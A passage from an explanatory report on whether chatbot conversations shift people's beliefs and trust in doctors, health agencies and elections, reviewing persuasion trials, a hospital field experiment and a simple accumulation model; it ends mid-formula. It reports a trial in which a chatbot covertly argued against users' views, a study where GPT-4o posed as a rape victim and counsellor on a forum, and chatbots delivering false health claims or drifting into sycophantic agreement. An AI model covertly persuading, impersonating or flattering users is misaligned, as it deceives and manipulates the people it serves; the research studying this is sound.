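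The most common reservation, which 15% of people gave, was that climate change has natural causes. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic cost of climate policies. Of these, only the first contradicts climate science. Someone can accept everything climate scientists say about warming and still worry about her heating bill, so easing that worry wouldn't necessarily change her trust in scientists.

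Trials with people who doubted the science found smaller changes. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports two experiments in which climate sceptics had short conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, with 949 people, participants became slightly less confident in their views and slightly more willing to take environmental action. In the second, with 333 people, scepticism itself also fell modestly, and support for climate policies rose modestly. The effects were "modest, inconsistent across studies and prone to decay over time", according to the published summary.

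People don't seem to need to like a chatbot for it to change their views. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes an earlier experiment in which sceptics found a conversation with GPT-3 disappointing but came away more supportive of the scientific consensus. Outside a study, though, dislike may keep people from starting a second conversation. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had Americans use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, and those who already accepted the consensus found its answers more credible than others did. If that pattern holds in ordinary use, the people with the most mistaken beliefs will be the least likely to go back for correction.

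### When beliefs change and trust doesn't

These trials mostly measured beliefs and intentions about one subject. Sehgal and colleagues also looked for wider effects, but parents who had become keener on the HPV vaccine were no keener on flu or COVID-19 vaccines, and scored no differently on a measure of general vaccine hesitancy. The researchers asked about trust in public health institutions before the conversations but didn't test it as an outcome afterwards.

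Hou and colleagues found that parents could act differently without a clear change in confidence. The share with high confidence in the HPV vaccine rose by 5.1 percentage points among parents with the chatbot and 2.5 points among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps many parents had never doubted the vaccine and just needed to know whether their daughter was old enough or where to book. The confidence measure covered only the importance, safety and effectiveness of one vaccine, so we can infer little from it about trust in doctors or the government.

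*Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026), a review of the field, defines vaccine confidence as trust in the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, in healthcare systems and in the people who make vaccine policy. A survey could therefore show a rise in "confidence" even if people had changed their minds only about vaccine safety and not about healthcare systems or policymakers.

Willingness to be vaccinated and trust in health authorities can even move in opposite directions. Nan cites research in which openness about a vaccine's risks sometimes made people temporarily less willing to get it, but strengthened their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance and could erode trust. If a chatbot gave Ruth an honest list of side effects, she might hesitate over Thursday's appointment but be more inclined to believe the health agency about the next outbreak. If a trial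 measured only her intention to vaccinate, the chatbot would appear to have done harm.

Distrust may also be harder to correct than a false belief, because the evidence for a vaccine comes largely from the institutions people distrust. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts of chatbot conversations in which Costello and colleagues tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. One participant objected, "I am not as quick to trust official government sources". Others thought the chatbot naive for believing what it had read. People who reason this way can reject accurate statistics no matter how many the chatbot gives them.

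Wardle and colleagues argue that randomised trials of short-term attitude change can't fully explain such resistance, and that researchers should also find out what users think a chatbot is and whose interests they think it serves. That seems right for trust in particular. Two parents' support for a vaccine may rise by the same ten points, one because the chatbot explained the evidence and the other because she believes a machine has no reason to lie. The second parent may now trust chatbots more without trusting medicine any more than before.

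### False answers in a friendly style

Even if people mostly regard chatbots as only somewhat accurate, they may not reject obviously bad medical advice. An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar suggests that this depends partly on the chatbot's tone. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and received an answer containing false information, in either a more or a less conversational style.

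People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when Liao called the claims "ridiculous", such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The researchers think that people normally trust a machine less because it lacks human intuition, and that a conversational style weakens this reaction.

This seems to conflict with the HPV trial, in which the chattier chatbot persuaded parents less, but that chatbot also wrote less than half as much. Its shorter replies may have persuaded less because they contained fewer claims, even if a friendly tone makes each claim easier to believe. Many chatbots are both friendly and long-winded, so they could have both advantages.

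Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to click it, and the rest had to click it before continuing. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. Some of them may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the fall in their trust.

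The experiment shows how a false claim could overcome a user's doubts. It doesn't show whether the man who believes in ginger would then lose faith in his oncologist, because it measured only trust in the chatbot and belief in its answers. He might still trust his oncologist and take the ginger along with the chemotherapy.

The researchers also supplied the false answers themselves. Most chatbots in Timoneda's audit kept close to established science when they weren't instructed to mislead. When they are, what they say probably depends on the developer, as it did with conspiracy theories. Developers may guard medical topics more carefully than conspiracy theories about the moon landings, but users can't tell from a friendly, confident answer which safeguards a chatbot has.

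### Does trusting a chatbot mean trusting doctors less?

Surveys tend to find a positive relationship between trust in chatbots and trust in doctors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) surveyed 546 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Those who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also trusted doctors more, with a correlation of 0.49. On a five-point scale, trust in doctors as a source of health information averaged 3.82, compared with 3.66 for chatbots, which ranked slightly above family and friends.

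In 48 interviews, Ding and Wang heard two explanations for this. When the AI and the doctor agreed, patients took the AI's answer as a second opinion supporting the doctor. The AI also explained what a hurried doctor hadn't, such as why a test was necessary, and some patients became less suspicious that they were paying for treatment they didn't need.

When the chatbot and a doctor disagreed, trust in the doctor could fall. One participant had a radiating pain that, according to the AI, could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the participant lost some trust in the first doctor. But she had relied on another doctor, not the chatbot, to settle the matter. Losing trust in a doctor who may have missed something is also different from losing trust in medicine.

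A correlation of 0.49 doesn't show that AI builds trust in doctors, because people who are trusting in general will rate both highly. The survey also included only people who had seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months. It therefore left out the people the replacement argument is about, those who had stopped going because a chatbot seemed good enough.

Correlations in vaccine research can look less reassuring. Nan reports that people who search extensively for vaccine information are often more hesitant. Searching may expose them to misinformation, or they may search because they already have doubts. Ruth's case fits either explanation.

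Patients' own accounts also suggest that they mostly trust doctors over chatbots. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewees checked what chatbots told them against their doctors' explanations, and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted. But patients often don't tell their doctors what a chatbot said, so the doctors can't correct its mistakes. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 people, only 6% considered AI health information more trustworthy than traditional sources, but 78% had never discussed it with a health professional. Several of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid their use of AI because they thought the doctor would take it as a sign of distrust.

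Replacement may be more likely among people who already distrust medicine. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults health advice randomly attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Overall, people found the advice more credible when they thought it came from the human nurse. But compared with less sceptical people, those more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

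Landrum and colleagues suggest that AI may redistribute trust in health advice without reducing it everywhere. A sceptic who won't listen to a nurse may accept the same correct advice from a chatbot, but if the chatbot is wrong, she has nobody she trusts to correct it. The experiment randomised the source of the advice, not people's scepticism, so it can't show that using chatbots makes anyone sceptical.

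### What happened in a hospital

The best causal evidence on whether chatbots replace professional medical advice comes from a hospital in Sichuan province, China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised access to a medical chatbot across 11,666 outpatient visits in the summer of 2025. One group of patients received a link to the chatbot when they booked, about a day before seeing the doctor, and the others didn't. Users saw an on-screen reminder that the chatbot did not replace professional advice.

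The chatbot was consistently more cautious about treatments than about tests. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to safeguards that AI companies build in partly to avoid legal liability. A company could be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, but is unlikely to be sued over an unnecessary blood test.

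This slant carried over into treatment. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a level of about 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Only 17.1% of the patients with a link used it before their visit. If the link did nothing to the patients who ignored it, the effect on those who used the chatbot must have been much larger:

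$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{share who used it}} = \frac{4.6}{0.171} \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

However, patients with access to the chatbot didn't abandon their doctors. They were just as likely as other patients to attend the appointment, buy the medicines the doctor prescribed and complete the tests. They also visited the hospital about as often between October and December. If chatbots were replacing doctors, missed appointments would be an obvious sign.

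In a survey after the visits, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Patients with access were also slightly less satisfied and found communication less smooth. Doctors who had seen such patients also reported lower compliance, but said they were easier to talk to and described their symptoms more clearly.

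The drop in intended compliance is probably real but smaller than it looks. Dividing the 5.5-point drop by the 17.1% who used the chatbot gives a fall of about 32 points among users, to 58% intending to comply fully. It would be strange for so large a fall not to affect purchases of medicine. Only about 11% of patients with access to the chatbot answered the survey, compared with 13.5% of the same doctors' patients without access. Among patients with access, chatbot users may have been more likely to answer than non-users, or satisfied patients may have been less likely to answer.

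Intending to follow every instruction is also not the same as trusting a doctor. Chen and colleagues note that overprescription is well documented in China, and a patient who asks whether she needs an antibiotic may be right to. Prescriptions fell mainly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and hardly changed among those who insisted on their own authority. This looks more like patients negotiating with doctors than patients following a chatbot's instructions. The researchers don't say whether patients ended up better or worse off, since some of the prescriptions doctors didn't write may have been necessary.

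The cautious slant matters for Ruth as well. A chatbot that attaches a warning to nearly every medicine may do the same with vaccines. A worried parent would then read more about side effects than the evidence justifies, even if the chatbot had no tendency to flatter her. The trial can't confirm this, because it excluded children and didn't study vaccines. Its patients were also mostly rural, with no family doctor and about nine minutes per consultation. A chatbot might have less influence on someone who has known her doctor for twenty years.

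Chatbots may displace health agencies more easily than doctors. In the survey by Pasquini and colleagues, only 29% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans who got information from government health agencies rated it as highly accurate, not far above the 18% for chatbots. Agencies also don't have appointments where they can answer a patient's doubts, though they can run their own chatbots, as the World Health Organization (WHO) does with Florence. Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026), in *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, found that people who thought Florence competent also saw the WHO as more committed to dialogue with the public, but people who already liked the WHO may have rated its chatbot more favorably. Ruth loses trust in the agencies first, but the Sichuan trial covered only patients' views of their doctors.

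## Do the effects add up over weeks of ordinary use?

The Sichuan trial gave patients a chatbot for one appointment, but Ruth's doubts grew over months. Each of her conversations may have moved her only slightly. Her beliefs by autumn would then depend on how often she had these conversations, how far each moved her, and how quickly she drifted back in between. The best evidence on this is the eight-week field trial by Velez and colleagues, which found a very small effect on opinions about one policy. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on support for democracy or trust in medicine.

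### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which people first receive a message and then accept it. Chen and colleagues, who ran the immigration trial, apply this to chatbots. The effect on the electorate is the average effect of a conversation multiplied by the share of voters who have one. If a conversation raises support for a policy by ten percentage points but only one voter in a hundred has it, support in the whole electorate rises by a tenth of a point. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, so they measure only how far people accept it.

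Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK's 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look into current affairs or political issues before the vote. Of these people, 47% thought doing so had influenced their perspective. When asked where they had got political information in the previous four weeks, 9% of respondents named chatbots, 54% named television and 27% named newspapers.

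Politics looks much rarer when counted by conversation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks and ask for voting advice about once every 19 years. A broader category, which also covers public policy, social issues and help with government services, made up 5.75% of conversations.

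The British and American figures can both be true, because a person who asks a chatbot one question about a party's tax plans counts towards the 13% even if her other forty conversations that month are about recipes and spreadsheets. But the difference between the figures matters here, because effects can add up over weeks only if the same person keeps returning to the same subject.

People do talk to Claude about politics more when they have an election to vote in. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primary elections in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. The primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%, but that share was very low to begin with, about the same as for home furnishing. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5%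 of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September.

Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races and on ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Voters often know almost nothing about these contests, so an answer could influence them a lot, and the effect would only have to last until they filled in the ballot. A chatbot could therefore affect a vote on a local judge without any build-up over weeks, whereas a gradual loss of faith in elections would need many conversations or a few very effective ones.

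### The price of a voter's attention

A campaign that wants people to talk to its chatbot has to find them and persuade them to start. Chen and colleagues estimated what this costs by dividing the price of reaching one person by the chance of changing that person's mind:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost per person reached}}{\text{share of those people persuaded}}$$

They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey experiment. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk.

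| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| A video advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Chatbots look cheaper than adverts only because Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect in real life, while adverts would keep just 1% of the effect measured in a survey. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked, and the median was 14%. Using 14% for adverts would have put their cost at about $7 per persuaded voter. Using 14% for chatbots too would have put theirs at roughly $340 to $530.

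Getting large numbers of people to chat was also hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering payment, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or fewer than one in a hundred. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Tadepalli reports that when a campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of those targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three people per thousand targeted.

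Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated adverts, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because adverts differ from conversations and many other things affect elections. But it does suggest that nobody was secretly using AI to sway large numbers of voters.

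An AI company doesn't have this problem, because its users already open the chatbot every day. It could add a political argument to those conversations at almost no cost. Velez and colleagues built their trial to test this.

### Eight weeks with a hidden agenda

Velez and colleagues made their own chatbot, with web search, file uploads and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could choose between two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They could also bring over a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. People used it for four weeks before the main trial began, and their trust in it rose slightly. The team then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

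- 1,422 people spent eight weeks with a version that secretly argued against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI).
- 1,106 people spent the eight weeks with the ordinary version.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The stealth version of the chatbot was told that it could mention UBI once, in passing, when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and add a sentence or two for or against it. If there was no suitable opening, it was to leave UBI out. For example, if a man asked for help with a budget after his employer had cut his hours, the chatbot might end its advice by remarking that some people favour a regular payment to everyone for times like these. Another model checked these remarks and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

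The researchers paid participants in all three groups $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of UBI. The team then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, the share had risen to only 60%, although the researchers had picked UBI partly because it comes up easily. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

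After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued for, with a margin of error from zero to 0.07. One open conversation moved views by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In the hypothetical vote on UBI, the stealth effect was one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. Even among people who received an argument for the assigned side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also short. Sentences that named UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. This fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly by making many claims. The chatbot also hedged, especially when assigned to argue against UBI, often acknowledging the policy's benefits before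 raising doubts.

### Did more exposure do more?

If the effects added up, the stealth group should have drifted further from the others every week. Across seven weekly surveys, none of the differences between them was distinguishable from zero, and the differences showed no clear upward trend.

People who received more arguments didn't change their views more either. Because people who often talk about the economy may differ in other ways, Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the treatment to predict who would get more arguments. They replayed these conversations with the stealth instruction switched on and counted how often the chatbot raised UBI. The third of participants predicted to get the most arguments went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to get the fewest, but the effect on their views was no larger.

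These two results count against rapid accumulation, but the trial couldn't have detected slow accumulation. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of nearly ±0.04 SD, so the trial would have missed a gradual rise from zero to 0.03 SD. The comparison between heavily and lightly exposed people has the same weakness. The most exposed third had only about one more conversation than the least exposed third. If each conversation adds about 0.02 SD, the expected gap between the groups is also about 0.02 SD, far too small for the trial to detect.

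A further analysis suggests that the arguments did change people's views, but that the effect wore off within days. The effect was 0.099 SD among participants who, in the 24 hours before the final survey, had talked about something that gave the chatbot an opening, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the previous week. The team warns against reading this as cause and effect, because people who discuss money the day before a survey aren't a random group. If the pattern is real, most of the effect of a passing remark fades before the next one.

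### What users noticed

Although the stealth chatbot was restrained, people who used it were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary version to think it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 SD in each case. Velez and colleagues conclude that companies risk losing customers if they push secret persuasion harder.

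The downside was small, however, and showed up only in what people said. The stealth group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot about as much. They were also paid to stay, so we can't tell from the trial how many would have left without payment.

The team also generated more forceful replies to 437 real opening messages, then scored both versions with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The less forceful reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. This penalty applies to arguments that users don't want to hear, so a sycophantic chatbot would probably avoid it by agreeing with its users. The stealth trial provides little evidence about how such agreement affects people's views, because its chatbot always argued against what they already believed.

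### What the trial leaves open

Some features of the trial probably made its effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. UBI gets little attention in American politics, so people's views on it are unusually easy to change. Participants had to talk to the chatbot often to earn their money, and the home page steered them towards the economy. On a divisive issue such as abortion, people's views would probably change less and the chatbot would have fewer chances to bring it up.

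Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller. A company could let its chatbot make more than one remark per conversation, train the model to be persuasive, or steer its web searches towards sources on one side. Participants had also agreed to take part knowing that they might see persuasive material. The study lasted eight weeks, whereas many people will use the same assistant for years.

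The most important limit for Ruth's story is that the trial didn't measure whether people had become less committed to democracy or less willing to rely on doctors and health agencies. Its main outcome was support for UBI. The team also cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. We therefore don't know whether even that 0.034 SD effect lasted.

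The side experiment on social media comes slightly closer to measuring trust in science. Velez and colleagues asked participants whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. People whose chatbot had praised social media were less inclined to say scientists agree than those who got a balanced view. The difference was 0.19 SD at first and still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later, but a week after that it could have been chance. This shows that a chatbot can change people's views of what scientists believe, and that the change can last about two months, longer than most of the change in their other opinions. It doesn't show that they trusted scientists any less, and the evidence on whether social media harms mental health is mixed.

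### A simple model of accumulation

Some arithmetic helps to show when small pushes could become a large shift. Suppose a person's attitude has moved by $A_t$ standard deviations after $t$ weeks. Each week a share $d$ of the existing shift fades. In the same week, the person meets $k$ persuasive remarks, and each adds $e$:

$$A_t = (1 - d)\,A_{t-1} + k e$$

Early on, there is little to fade, so the shift grows by nearly $ke$ a week. As it grows, the weekly loss grows too, until the two cancel out. The shift then levels off at

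$$A_{\infty} = \frac{k e}{d}$$

The trials suggest rough values. People in the stealth group had about 2.2 conversations that mentioned UBI in eight weeks, so $k$ is about 0.3 a week. The effect of the social media conversations shrank from 0.17 to 0.06 SD in eight weeks, or about 12% a week. In the immigration trial by Chen and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale in five weeks, or about 11% a week. A reasonable $d$ is about 0.13, so half of any shift is gone in five weeks. Nobody has measured $e$ directly, but 0.02 SD per remark gives about the right total.

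With these values, the shift is 0.006 SD after one week and 0.011 after two. It reaches about 0.03 at eight weeks, close to what the trial found, and levels off near 0.05. The value of $e$ was chosen to produce the match at eight weeks, so the match isn't evidence for the model. All of the inputs are illustrative, but under them eight weeks would produce about two-thirds of the final effect, and another year of the same treatment would add little.

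For the shift to become large, at least one of the three inputs has to change a lot.

| Scenario | $k$ (per week) | $e$ (SD) | $d$ | After eight weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly as in the field trial | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Shifts fade much more slowly | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 SD | 0.20 SD |
| The chatbot uses every opening | 2.25 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.23 SD | 0.35 SD |
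| The user asks about the subject every week and gets a lopsided answer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 SD | 0.38 SD |
| One openly persuasive conversation about every four weeks | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.47 SD | 0.69 SD |

The third scenario is plausible. Velez and colleagues estimate that each participant had about 18 conversations in which the chatbot could have raised UBI, and it did so in only 11% of them. A less cautious company could have its chatbot raise the subject in all of them. But the trial gives little reason to expect that the eighteenth remark would work as well as the first, or that nobody would get annoyed.

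The fourth scenario is closest to Ruth's. She brings up vaccines herself, so the chatbot's whole answer is about the subject that worries her. People also ask chatbots for advice about medicine far more often than about elections, so a null result on UBI would be only partly reassuring about medicine. But the 0.05 SD in that row is a guess, because no trial has measured how far one well-meaning but badly balanced answer moves a worried parent. If the true figure is 0.01, Ruth ends up less than a tenth of an SD from where she started.

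The model assumes that every remark pushes the same way, while real users also hear from friends, doctors and newspapers, some of whom argue the opposite. It also counts the tenth repetition of an argument as much as the first, so the last row of the table is probably too high. The effects of passing remarks may also fade faster than those of whole conversations. If half of each shift disappeared every week, the total effect would never exceed the trial's 0.034 SD.

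The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that everything eventually fades. Some of the effect in the contest between AI and expert persuaders lasted for months. If a tenth of every push never faded, the shift would keep growing for as long as the pushes continued. With the field trial's values, it would still be small after a year, about 0.07 SD, but after ten years it would reach about 0.35 SD, as much as one open conversation achieves immediately. Ten years of pushes in the same direction is a lot to assume, especially when companies replace their models every few months. Still, an eight-week trial can't rule this out, and people may use these assistants for decades.

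### Does trust in the chatbot grow?

Each remark could also become more effective as users get used to the chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this over five days. They asked people to spend 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. The analysis covers 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another group's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about the user.

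Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation hardly affected these trends. But after the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the plain one. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to be personal may have put people off.

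People who used the plain chatbot or the one with a memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice, including acquaintances, friends and experts on the subject. People whose chatbot worked from the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made file on its user feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

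This looks like an early version of the replacement problem in medicine, but the study can't establish that chatbots caused it. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so there is no comparison group to rule out that five days of surveys about their relationships changed people's answers. The conversations were also about personal life, where an "expert" might be a counsellor. People who become less comfortable asking a counsellor about their marriage may still trust their doctor as much as before.

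If people become more willing to take advice over time, $e$ would rise from week to week, and the shift could keep growing for longer than the simple model predicts. In the UBI trial, the effect was larger among people who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 SD, against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance. If trust had multiplied the effect of each remark during the trial's eight weeks, the weekly surveys should have shown some sign of it, but they didn't.

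Long familiarity could also change the chatbot more than the user. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement and others debated with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Both shifted more when the chatbot knew something about the user, and both were most likely to shift after the user told a personal story.

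This was a single session, so it is not direct evidence about months of use. But it suggests that a chatbot with a good memory may be poorly suited to gradually converting users to someone else's cause, because it tends to adopt their views. For people who already distrust elections or vaccines, the chatbot's influence would be toward more distrust, and if it remembers their last complaint, it could raise it again in the next conversation.

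Other studies of repeated use have mostly measured social and emotional effects. Akbulut and colleagues cite one in which longer exposure to sycophantic advice left people less satisfied with human company. In medicine, the closest to a multi-week trial is the Chinese study of a vaccine chatbot, in which two weeks of access raised bookings for daughters' HPV vaccines. This suggests weeks of access can matter when people want the information, but the effect may have come from one useful conversation rather than a gradual build-up.

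### Would heavier use or stronger models change the result?

Chen and colleagues thought in 2025 that chatbots weren't yet a substantial persuasive threat to democracies, but expected the risk to grow as people used and trusted them more. Heavier use would raise $k$, because someone who consults a chatbot about every email, purchase and news story gives it many more chances to mention something than someone who opens it twice a week. In the UBI trial, the stealth effect was larger among the heaviest users of the platform, though most of the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

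Stronger models would presumably raise $e$, but probably not by enough on their own. In the British policy trials, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, compared with an average effect of 9.4 points. If passing remarks became more persuasive by the same proportion, the ceiling in the simple model would rise from 0.046 SD to only about 0.054 SD. A stronger model could have a larger effect by finding natural openings for remarks that a weaker one misses, or by judging which remark a particular person won't resent.

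Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks experiments test too narrow a skill. Linch's definition of persuasion in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) also includes building long relationships, directing people's attention and changing what they think everyone else believes. An AI that did these things better than any politician might not need to win an argument about UBI. It could become the friend whose opinion a person checks before forming her own, or convince her that nobody she knows still believes the official vote count. Linch considers it reasonably likely that AI will soon be more persuasive than the best humans.

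Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doesn't think the effects have added up yet. Linch puts AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, somewhere between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. The main reason Linch doesn't put it higher is that the effects seen in experiments have hardly appeared in the world. Tadepalli agrees that they have hardly appeared, and adds that participants in experiments treat the chatbot as a trusted source by default.

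Experiments may also understate what a model can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly had it post on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th. There it also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which few ethics boards would allow in a trial.

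The gap between those scores is hard to interpret because one test measured how persuasive an argument looked to a contractor, and the other measured how often forum users said it had changed their minds. Those users had also come looking for an argument, so they were already paying the attention that real-world persuaders struggle to get. The lying is more worrying than the percentile. A chatbot that poses as a fellow parent whose child was injured by a vaccine could be far more effective than the kind Velez and colleagues deliberately tested, which adds a polite sentence about policy.

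## Does changing one belief change others?

Ruth never asked her chatbot about elections. After she came to doubt vaccines, she began to doubt vote counts on her own, because officials who would hide one thing seemed likely to hide another. If beliefs generally influence each other like this, most trials so far understate chatbots' effects, since they measured little beyond the belief the chatbot argued about. The evidence is mixed. People who give up one conspiracy theory become somewhat less inclined to believe others, but people who change their minds about a policy mostly keep their other opinions. Nobody seems to have tested whether distrusting health agencies leads people to distrust elections.

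### Beliefs as a network

Psychologists often picture a person's beliefs as a network in which beliefs influence one another. Vlasceanu, Dyckovsky and Coman (2024), in *A Network Approach to Investigate the Dynamics of Individual and Collective Beliefs*, propose a version called BENDING (Beliefs, Evidence, Norms, Dynamic Information Networked Graphs). It connects beliefs to the evidence for them and to perceived norms, a person's ideas about what other people think and do. Ruth might believe that a vaccine is safe because her doctor says so and because she assumes that every parent she knows vaccinates. If a chatbot makes her doubt what her doctor said, her assumption about other parents still supports the belief. Vlasceanu and colleagues think this interdependence helps explain why beliefs so often survive attempts to change them.

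As Guingrich and colleagues explain this model, a change in one belief affects each neighbouring belief according to the strength of the tie between them, so central beliefs matter more than outlying ones. New evidence and experience can also strengthen or weaken the ties.

*Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) offers a more mathematical theory, in which people try to reduce inconsistency among their beliefs, but only when they notice it. For example, believing that vaccines prevent disease is inconsistent with believing that they are dangerous, because the first is a reason to get vaccinated and the second is a reason not to. A person could still hold both beliefs for years if she never thought about them together.

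The theory gives each belief $b_i$ a value from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The tie between two beliefs, $\omega_{ij}$, is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. The inconsistency of the whole set is

$$H = -\sum_i \tau_i b_i - \sum_{ij} \omega_{ij} b_i b_j$$

where $\tau_i$ stands for outside influences on a belief, such as news or scientific findings. A lower $H$ means that the beliefs fit together better.

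Suppose Ruth's belief that vaccines are safe is at 0.8, her belief that health agencies are honest is at 0.6, and the tie between them is 0.5. Ignoring outside influences, $H$ is $-0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6$, or −0.24. A chatbot then moves her belief about vaccines to −0.4, which raises $H$ to 0.12. She can restore consistency by trusting the agencies less. If that belief drops to −0.6, $H$ falls to −0.12. But she can also return to her old view of vaccines, which brings $H$ back to −0.24. The formula allows both outcomes, so a pull towards consistency doesn't mean doubt will spread.

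How strongly she feels this pull depends on attention. In a simpler version of the theory, Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, give the probability that a belief moves to a particular new value as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta H}}$$

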